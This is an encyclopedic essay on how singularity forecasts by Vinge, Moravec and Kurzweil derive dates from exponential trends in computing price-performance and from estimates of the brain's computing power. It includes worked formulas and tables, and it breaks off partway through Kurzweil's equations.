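# Exponential trends in computing and connectivity as a basis for singularity forecasts

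## What singularity forecasts claim and the growth curves they use

The technological singularity is a forecast transition after which intelligence greater than human drives change. The idea is older than the personal computer, but it took its present form in the 1980s and 1990s, when several writers tied it to the steady growth of computer power and networks. This made it possible to forecast a date by calculating, from how fast computers improve and how much computing a mind needs, when machines will have enough.

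### The argument in four steps

The best-known early version comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and based this largely on the trend in computer hardware. If one sets the growth of networks beside that of computers, the argument runs:

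1. Computing power and connectivity (the number of people and machines on networks, and the bandwidth between them) grow exponentially.
2. This growth will continue for some decades.
3. At some level of computing power or connectivity, machines, or networks together with their users, exceed human intelligence.
4. Superhuman intelligence then drives progress, which accelerates until people can no longer predict it.

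These steps need different kinds of support. Anyone can check past growth against the speeds and prices of real machines. Continued growth is an extrapolation, and Vinge (2005) presented it as one in a later talk, assuming that computation keeps improving exponentially for a few more decades and then asking what follows. The step from computing to intelligence converts operations per second into something that has no agreed unit. The last step is the causal claim that smarter minds make progress faster, which could be false even if hardware improved as forecast.

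Some forecasters predict faster-than-exponential growth. They argue that once computers do the research that improves computers, each doubling of computing power will take less time than the one before, and computing power will grow without limit as a finite date approaches.

### What the forecasters measure

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the number grows 1,024-fold in twenty years. The law describes how many transistors manufacturers have managed to fit on a chip, but it doesn't measure a computer's speed or cost.

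Forecasters who try to date a singularity usually use price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum, usually 1,000 dollars, buys. A 2,000-dollar machine that performs ten billion calculations per second has a price-performance of five billion per 1,000 dollars. This figure can rise without an increase in the transistor count if chips get cheaper or designers make better use of them. Forecasters can also calculate it for machines without transistors, which lets them draw a single trend across several technologies. Vinge described a trend of this kind in 2005, with hardware improvement lying on top of the curves of the individual technologies.

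The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that writers on the singularity describe different quantities as accelerating. Some mean intelligence, Kurzweil means computations per second per dollar, several others mean economic growth, and the physicist Eric Chaisson means the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Growth in one of these quantities does not imply equal growth in the others. The number of calculations that 1,000 dollars buys can double in two years without intelligence or wealth doubling.

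### Five growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its percentage rate and doubling time stay constant. In double-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" includes the claim that computing grows this way. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to a power of the quantity itself. An S-curve, whose standard form is the logistic curve, starts out exponentially and levels off at a ceiling.

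The table shows how a quantity that starts at 1 grows along each of these curves over ten periods. The exponential doubles once per period. The double-exponential doubles five times in the first five periods and ten times in the next five. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbola is 10/(10 − t), where t is the number of periods elapsed.

| Period | Linear | S-curve | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
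|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 6 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 72 | 256 | 1,142 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 84 | 512 | 5,446 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 91 | 1,024 | 32,768 | infinite |

For most of the table, the hyperbola has the lowest values of the five curves. It doesn't catch up with the straight line until period 9, and it stays below the exponential until about period 9.99. It then reaches 10,000 at period 9.999 and has no finite value at period 10. The exponential and double-exponential are far larger for almost the whole stretch, yet both remain finite at every period. The size of a quantity is therefore a poor guide to whether its curve has an asymptote, which depends on how the growth rate changes as the quantity grows.

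A single equation makes this exact. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses it as a model of how knowledge grows:

X′ = g · X^φ

Here X is the quantity, X′ is its rate of increase, g is a positive constant, and the exponent φ sets how strongly the rate of increase depends on X. If φ equals 1, the solution is the exponential X = X₀ · e^(gt), where X₀ is the starting value, and X is finite at every time t. If φ equals 2, the solution is X = X₀ / (1 − gX₀t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(gX₀) because the denominator shrinks to zero. The hyperbola in the table is this second case, with g = 0.1 and X₀ = 1.

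Any φ above 1 makes the quantity infinite at a finite date. Setting φ to 1.01, with the other numbers unchanged, moves that date from period 10 to period 1,000. A φ below 1 gives growth slower than exponential. Double-exponential growth does not fit this equation for any φ, because its percentage rate rises exponentially with time, not as a power of the quantity. It eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

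### A threshold or an asymptote

A forecaster who extrapolates an exponential can date the singularity only by choosing a level and finding when the curve passes it. An exponential has the same shape everywhere, so the level matters only because somebody has compared it with a human brain, and the date depends on the estimate of the human level. A hyperbola has a vertical asymptote, which gives a date without any estimate of what human intelligence requires. That date depends instead on φ being above 1 and staying there.

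Reaching a threshold does not require accelerating progress. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly and eventually exceeds it. He credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, with observing that this could still surprise people. They barely notice differences between machines far less intelligent than they are, so they overlook steady progress until machines pass through the fairly narrow range of human intelligence. In this scenario, exponential growth only makes the crossing happen sooner.

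An S-curve crosses the threshold only if its ceiling is above it. In the table, the exponential passes 1,000 just before period 10 and the S-curve never does, though the two were almost identical for the first two periods. Growth in anything that consumes material resources must slow eventually. Sandberg points out that even a civilization expanding into space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. Knowledge may be able to grow much further, since Sandberg puts the physical limit on the information that a system one metre in size and one kilogram in mass can hold at around 10^43 bits. Showing that exponential growth must end therefore does little to refute a threshold forecast, and a critic has to show that growth levels off before it reaches the threshold.

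Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is infinite progress in finite time, which he says few writers, if any, find plausible. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat an asymptote in a model as the sign of an abrupt change of regime. The equation may fit well for a while, but some neglected factor takes over before the date at which it reaches infinity. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), Vinge conceded that the suggestion of something "going infinite" was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He had meant it in the mathematical modelling sense, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it.

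### Three claims under one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that the word "singularity" covered at least three distinct claims: that technological change will become extremely fast (which he called Verticality), that minds far more capable than human ones will exist (Superintelligence), and that people living before the transition cannot know what comes after it (Unpredictability).

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Mature nanotechnology might transform industry within a few years while humans remained the most intelligent beings, which would be rapid change without superintelligence. Superhuman machines might be held back by slow experiments and factories, making change gradual. And if their makers chose the machines' goals, people might foresee much of the machines' behavior. Bostrom himself doubted Unpredictability, as did several of the other commentators.

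Forecasters combine different claims about the singularity. Vinge, pressed in 1998, reduced his position to two points, that a few more years of technical progress would plausibly produce superhuman intelligence and that later progress would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He treated Verticality as a plausible side effect. Kurzweil puts accelerating change first. In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of an earlier paper, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the word to mean a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. His definition does not include unpredictability. Eden's account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and he notes that Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no special break in history.

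Forecasts that combine these claims are not always consistent. Yudkowsky (2007) divided singularity thinkers into three schools along much the same lines, and argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who trusts a smooth curve enough to predict what computers will do decades after the transition cannot also hold that the world after it is unknowable. An intelligence explosion in Yudkowsky's strong sense also need not follow a smooth exponential.

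After Vinge softened "unknowable" to "less understandable", Hanson thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that a billion years of further technology might produce superhuman machines and a world that nobody today can picture. Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson was right that the controversy is about timing. The growth curves matter so much because, without them, the argument is only a claim about the very distant future that hardly anyone disputes.

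### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" has a longer history than the computing trend. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article for the American Mathematical Society, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

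Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence. Eden, for example, credits von Neumann with forecasting the singularity. But Ulam was paraphrasing, gave no date for the conversation, and did not separate von Neumann's words from his own. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written the first draft in haste. As Vinge noticed, the sentence is also about ordinary technical progress and its effect on human life, not superhuman machines. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. If Ulam meant the term strictly, which we can't know, it fits Unpredictability better than a curve shooting upwards.

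The British statistician Irving John Good introduced superintelligence to singularity forecasts in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he had given since October 1962. He opened by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

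Good's passage makes the fourth step of the argument three decades before Vinge's essay, but it establishes less about speed than the word "explosion" suggests. If each generation of machines takes as long to design as the one before and improves on it by the same factor, capability grows exponentially. If design time shrinks by the same proportion with each generation, infinitely many generations would arrive before a finite date. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth may level off. The passage does not establish which of these cases would hold.

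In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. The passage contains no measured trend from which a reader could have derived or corrected that date. Vinge proposed to supply such a trend from the record of computer hardware.

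## Vinge's argument from computer speed and brain-equivalent hardware

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own work, he calls the column his "first in-print fling" at the subject. The entry *Singularity* in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* reprints a passage from the column that begins "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Vinge, a novelist, thought this made the far future almost impossible to write about, and that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

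In the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Most of that period had passed by late 2026. He gave fixed years so that the forecast could be checked. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, and the deadline in a forecast like "within thirty years" moves each time someone repeats it.

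### Four routes and one hardware trend

Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might become a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes made him more confident, since any one of them would be enough.

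The four routes are not fully independent. Vinge wrote that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware. In comments added in 2003 and published with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he said that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly. A halt in hardware progress would therefore hold up all four, while a problem that affected only one would leave the others open. For example, if nobody ever finds the right programs for a thinking machine, people with very good computer interfaces might still reach superhuman intelligence.

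Vinge offered little evidence of his own for the hardware trend. He wrote that progress had followed "an amazingly steady curve in the last few decades" and cited *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He did argue that people would keep pursuing progress because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is a good argument that demand for faster computers will last, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can keep supplying them.

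Vinge also wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. Once a human-level machine exists, faster hardware is enough for what he called "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster. A program that thinks at human speed on one computer would do a year's thinking in under nine hours on a computer a thousand times as fast. He used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours in more than speed, and he doubted that speed alone could produce it. A thousand years of thinking by a dog, he suggested, would probably not add up to a single human insight. The hardware trend can therefore date only weak superhumanity, although Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity.

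Vinge expected progress to speed up afterwards, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to test every change in the real world, whereas people can imagine the results, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that could run such mental experiments much faster would outpace people by a comparable margin.

### How a speed becomes a date

The essay contains no calculation of the window, but the method behind forecasts of this kind is simple. It dates brain-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer that performs as many operations per second as the forecaster thinks a human brain performs. The forecaster needs that brain figure (B), the speed of today's computers in some price range (C), and the doubling time of that speed (D). Then:

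years to wait = D × log₂(B / C)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed for today's computer to match the brain. If the brain is 1,000 times as fast, about ten doublings are needed, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At 18 months per doubling, that takes 15 years.

By Vinge's account, Moravec's figures put brain-equivalent hardware ten to forty years away in 1992, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge did not explain how he chose 2005 and 2030, but those dates are close to the ends of this range.

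The match is a little awkward for Vinge, because he did not think brain-equivalent hardware would be enough. He expected programming a mind to be tricky, with many false starts, so machines would probably become self-aware only on hardware "substantially more powerful" than a brain. If programmers need a hundred times the brain's power, an 18-month doubling time adds ten years, and the far end of Vinge's window leaves no room for that delay. He also mentioned a possibility that could allow an earlier date, though he called it far-fetched. A human-equivalent mind could run on weaker hardware if its builders accepted that it would think slowly.

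### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, needed a piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers already knew how to program. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, went through the calculation:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles roughly ten images per second, so it makes about ten million such detections per second.
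2. A robot vision program takes about 100 computer instructions to make one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

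Moravec offered two checks on this figure. The first was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions per second, which would have required about 3 million MIPS on an ordinary computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he took the comparison as support. But he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If the machine had needed only a tenth of the computing power to win, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds very little.

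The second check, on memory, is somewhat better because it starts from different facts. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one byte each, they would hold 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so this again gives 100 million MIPS. However, one byte per synapse is an assumption, and the ratio of memory to speed comes from what computer buyers find convenient, so it may not apply to a brain.

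To predict when human-like machines would arrive, Moravec also had to decide how much one could cost. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason for anyone to use one to imitate a single person. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

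He then extrapolated from a chart of 150 computers built since 1900. Capacity, he found, had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He therefore expected suitable computers in the 2020s, and 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030.

The forecast depends heavily on which of these doubling times one uses. Moravec put the power available to an individual AI or robotics program in 1998 at 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of brain-equivalent hardware. Doubling every 12 months closes this gap around 2016, every 18 months around 2024, and every two years around 2033. His forecast of the 2020s therefore fits the pace of the 1980s better than the faster pace he saw in the 1990s.

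Many engineers expected the trend to end, but Moravec replied that they had expected this before. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers published long lists of obstacles to going further. Progress then sped up, because laboratories already had solutions that nobody had yet needed. This is a fair reason to discount such warnings, but it does not show that a solution will always be available. For the next decade, Moravec could point to working prototypes, and he expected chips with over 100,000 MIPS. For the thousandfold improvement still needed after that, he relied largely on a new kind of component that uses the wave behavior of electrons. Researchers had demonstrated these components mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero.

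### Why Moravec's dates kept moving

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his earlier forecasts had changed. In 1974 he counted switching operations in the brain and arrived at 10¹² operations per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this in about ten years by wiring together a million chips, for a few billion dollars. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he put the gap between computers and the brain at a factor of one million and again thought ten years could be enough to close it. At an 18-month doubling time, that would take thirty years, so this forecast too relied on somebody paying for much larger machines.

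In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. He got 10¹³ operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ operations per second, which he expected from a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

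Between 1974 and the late 1990s, Moravec's forecast date moved from about 1984 to about 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which accounts for only about ten years of the change at an 18-month doubling time. The rest comes mostly from the price he thought people would pay for a thinking machine, which fell from a few billion dollars to 1,000 dollars. That is a factor of a few million, or about 32 years of doublings.

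The change from *Mind Children* to the later estimate also shows how the doubling time affects the forecast date. The later estimate required ten times the power at a tenth of the price. That hundredfold increase in computing power per dollar should have delayed the date by another ten years, but it hardly moved because computers had begun to improve faster in the 1990s.

### Objections to the retina and later estimates

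Other researchers questioned the step from the retina to the whole brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He also preferred to compare neuron counts, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. This ratio is smaller than Moravec's, so it makes his estimate too large, although Sandberg took it to mean that the estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) too small. The upper end of Sandberg's range gives the same 10¹³ as *Mind Children*.

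Sandberg separately estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them, and assumed that each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction.

Moravec defended volume as the better measure. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice their size, so he expected evolution to get the most computing out of each cubic centimetre, however many neurons that took. He conceded that the retina might be unusually efficient, because vision matters so much, or unusually inefficient, because it has to be transparent.

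Another commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that structures inside each neuron might do much of the brain's computing. Moravec answered that his method already accounted for any such computing, because he had compared a program with the work of the whole retina, including whatever happens inside its cells. The comparison would fail only if the retina "provides results no one yet suspects".

The retina does seem to do more than Moravec assumed. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, noted that it can also anticipate motion, signal when something predicted is missing, and adapt to different lighting. Work with neural networks that predict the retina's output suggested that reproducing it takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith was very uncertain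 about these numbers, and the networks may use far more computing than the job requires. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is between 1,000 and a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

Carlsmith put more weight on a method that starts from signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought each neuron most plausibly fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arriving at synapses per second. He allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for the effect of each signal and arrived at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He argued that models of what makes a neuron fire, and plausibly models of learning, would fit in the same range.

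In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith estimated how many operations per second would be enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ are enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. The minimum could be much lower, since the brain may not work in the most efficient way. He also warned that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates, and that a real machine needs enough memory and fast enough access to it.

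Carlsmith's middle estimate is only ten times Moravec's, but his range covers a factor of 10,000, and neuroscientists have not agreed on a number. This uncertainty matters surprisingly little for forecasting.

### What an error in the brain estimate costs

If the true requirement is k times the estimate, the date moves by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ k. With an 18-month doubling time, each factor of ten moves the date by about five years. The table applies this to the estimates above, treating one instruction as roughly equal to one arithmetic operation, which is accurate enough when the estimates differ by factors of ten.

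| Estimate | Operations per second | Change in date from Moravec's 1998 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974, from switching operations | 10¹² | 10 years earlier |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, from the retina by neuron count | 10¹³ | 5 years earlier |
| Moravec, 1998, from the retina by volume | 10¹⁴ | none |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 5 years later |
| Sandberg, from columns in the cortex | 10¹⁶ | 10 years later |
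| Carlsmith, top of the plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 15 years later |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 35 years later |

Vinge described a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. The participants mostly agreed that a machine could have a mind, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that brain-equivalent hardware was ten to forty years away. One minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, in which case computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

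With an 18-month doubling time, hardware takes about 15 years to make up a shortfall of three orders of magnitude and about 50 years to make up ten. The two minorities' estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of ten million, yet the formula gives dates of about 2007 and 2042. If the doubling trend holds, even a very large error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast by only a few decades.

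Extra money has an equally modest effect. In the peer commentary, Moravec imagined 1,000 researchers who would reach human-level AI in year 20, with the cost of computing halving every year. If their funders kept only ten of them and gave each a machine a hundred times as powerful, the hardware would be ready in year 14, only six years sooner, and Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. He preferred working patiently towards AI around 2020 to campaigning for an expensive crash project.

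Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence for their dates because it mostly reflects the hardware trend they share. Forecasters who extrapolate similar trends will get similar dates even if they disagree widely about the brain's processing power. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared several estimates of that power and argued for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, close to the dates of Vinge and Moravec.

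### What a bend in the curve costs

The formula's result is much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time, because an error there applies to every remaining doubling. Suppose computers need to become a million times as fast, which is 20 doublings, and the first doubling takes 18 months.

| What happens | Years until brain-equivalent hardware |
|---|---|
| Everything goes as forecast | 30 |
| The brain turns out to need 10 times as much | 35 |
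| The brain turns out to need 1,000 times as much | 45 |
| Every doubling takes 3 years instead of 18 months | 60 |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before | 86 |
| Growth stops after a 100,000-fold improvement | never |

If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the slowdown would be hard to notice at first, because the second doubling would take less than two months longer than the first. The total wait, however, would almost triple. If growth stopped a factor of ten too early, the brain-equivalent machine would never arrive, whereas underestimating the brain's computing power tenfold would delay it by only five years. Critics who argue that the brain is more complicated than Vinge and Moravec thought are therefore disputing the part of the forecast where an error matters least, unless that complexity also keeps the growth from continuing.

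Vinge wrote that the singularity might never happen, rather than just slip to the 2040s, if the workshop's pessimists were right that hardware was ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to begin leveling off in the early 2000s. Engineers need software to design each new generation of chips, and the designs keep getting more complex. If computers are much further from intelligence than people think, engineers may be unable to automate enough of this work to sustain the trend. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats the size of the gap and the speed of progress as unrelated, while in Vinge's argument a large enough gap can flatten the curve before computers close it.

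Vinge thought people would probably see such a future as a golden age. They would have very powerful hardware and superb signal processing, but no machine would ever "wake up", and progress would end. He compared it to the future predicted by the biologist Gunther Stent, who had said that intelligence beyond the human level would overturn his prediction.

### How likely Vinge thought failure was

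Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously as time went on. In September 1998, in the mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked the outcomes he would bet on, while calling such a bet "really foolish". His first choice was a very sudden transition arising from networks of many small computers. His second was no singularity at all, because people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and fail to manage complexity. Computer enhancement of human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle transition named after a book by Gregory Stock. Vinge gave no probabilities, so the ranking doesn't show how much more likely he thought one outcome was than another. But he ranked failure above two of the routes to a singularity that he had proposed in 1993 or soon afterwards.

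In his 2003 comments, Vinge still found the window of 2005 to 2030 reasonable, but he added what he now considered the strongest argument against the singularity. People might build powerful enough hardware and never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind. His half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" holds that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would bring only linear growth in results. Linear growth could still eventually produce superhuman machines unless hardware stopped improving, and Vinge expected poor software to bring hardware progress to a halt in the end.

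He developed this in two talks in 2005. Vinge (2005), speaking in April at a conference of the computing association USENIX, warned his audience not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He recommended preparing for several scenarios and based three of his own on what might happen to Moore's law:

- **Collapse.** Growth ends in a catastrophe that leaves the world without working computers. Vinge worried that modern life depends on semiconductor chips that could all fail together, for example in an electromagnetic pulse.
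- **Saturation.** Growth levels off, either because hardware engineers run out of ideas or because programmers cannot manage complexity above a certain limit. Research in physics and materials science then flounders too, and programmers spend their time maintaining old software. Simple, large structures such as memory chips might go on improving for a while.
- **Continued growth.** Hardware keeps improving at least long enough for people to create their superhuman successors.

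He still considered continued growth the most likely outcome apart from the disasters. In September, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge said again that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" and listed signs that it was failing to arrive: large software projects fail, demand for hardware stops keeping up with Moore's law, and software becomes too weak to support radical hardware research. The point about demand fills a gap in his argument from competition. Companies and governments may want every advantage, but they will stop paying for faster chips if their programs can't make good use of them.

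These signs make his forecast easier to test than the range of dates alone, since people can look for them long before 2030. They are also somewhat at odds with his confidence in 1993, when he based his dates largely on a single trend. By 2005 he had kept the dates but was treating the continuation of that trend as one scenario among several.

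## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge assumed that computers would keep improving and asked what would follow. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built a reading machine for blind people, claimed to explain why computers would keep improving. He told the website *Edge* that most inventions fail because the conditions for them are not yet in place, so an inventor has to know what other technologies will be able to do by the time a project ends. He tracked trends in technology for his own business and came to see them as results of a single law. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set out this law and a formula for deriving dates from it.

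### Feedback, money and succession

Kurzweil applies the law to what he calls evolutionary processes, including biological evolution and the development of technology. Each stage of such a process produces tools that speed up the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2005, when Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, they used computers that filled in many details of the next design. Kurzweil argues that this feedback makes the speed, cost-effectiveness and overall power of a technology grow exponentially.

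Spending creates another feedback loop. As computers give better value, companies and governments spend more on them, and some of that money pays for further improvements. Kurzweil holds that this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially, so that progress is double-exponential.

Kurzweil calls a particular way of solving a problem a "paradigm", and he argues that each paradigm follows an S-curve that flattens as the technology reaches its limits. Shrinking the transistors on a flat chip is one paradigm, and Kurzweil agreed with the engineers who expected it to end. He expected a different technology to take over as the old curve flattened, so that the overall trend would consist of many S-curves, each steeper and higher than the last.

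Under Kurzweil's law, the price-performance of computers doubles about once a year, and the overall pace of technical progress doubles about once a decade. From the slower rate he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000. That total is correct if every year is counted at the pace reached by the end of its decade, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and so on. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Nobody can check either number, because there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress, and Kurzweil's evidence for the slower rate is largely a plot of milestones in evolution and history. He bases his dates for brain-equivalent hardware and the singularity on price-performance, which is easier to measure.

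### Forty-nine machines and five technologies

Kurzweil plotted the inflation-adjusted price-performance of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The earliest were electromechanical, like the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. Later machines used relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, but price-performance was growing long before them and continued to grow through all four changes of technology.

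Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. He found that price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He attributed the one-year figure to two trends. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every 24 months, and the circuits also ran twice as fast because they were smaller and electrons had less distance to travel. Computing power therefore quadrupled in 24 months, which is the same as doubling every 12. If circuits stopped getting faster, the doubling time would return to two years even while Moore's law held.

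A doubling time of one year is at the fast end of Kurzweil's figures. In his 2005 book, he found that the cost of a transistor cycle (one transistor switching once) halved every 1.1 years, the number of memory bits per dollar doubled every 1.5 years, and the speed of a single processor doubled every 1.8 years, though processors were also getting cheaper. He also compared two computers he had used. The one he worked on at MIT in 1967 cost millions of dollars and ran at 0.25 million instructions per second (MIPS), while his 2,000-dollar personal computer of 2004 ran at about 2,000 MIPS. He calculated that price-performance had doubled every 18.5 months between the two, and he thought that counting the better memory and software would shorten this.

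Kurzweil used the MIT computer again in a dispute with Ilkka Tuomi, who denied that computing had grown exponentially. He replied that if Tuomi were right, neither that computer nor the 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for 2,000 dollars could have existed, and that Tuomi was trying to prove that information technology was flat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the exchange in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* and concluded that the two men meant different things by "exponential". Tuomi meant growth at a constant percentage rate, and had never claimed that the growth was linear, whereas Kurzweil meant very fast growth. Kurzweil's reply does show that computers improved enormously, but two machines are not enough to determine the shape of the curve between them, on which his forecasts depend.

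Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) provide better evidence in *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*. They tested six long data series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and could reject growth at a constant percentage rate in all six. This supports Kurzweil's claim that growth had sped up, although a double exponential is only one of many curves that bend upwards on a logarithmic scale. Unlike Kurzweil, Nagy and colleagues thought the result raised doubts about whether such trends could last.

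### From feedback to a double exponential

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, Kurzweil derived the law from a few equations. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them, and t is time. The simplest version of the model has two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

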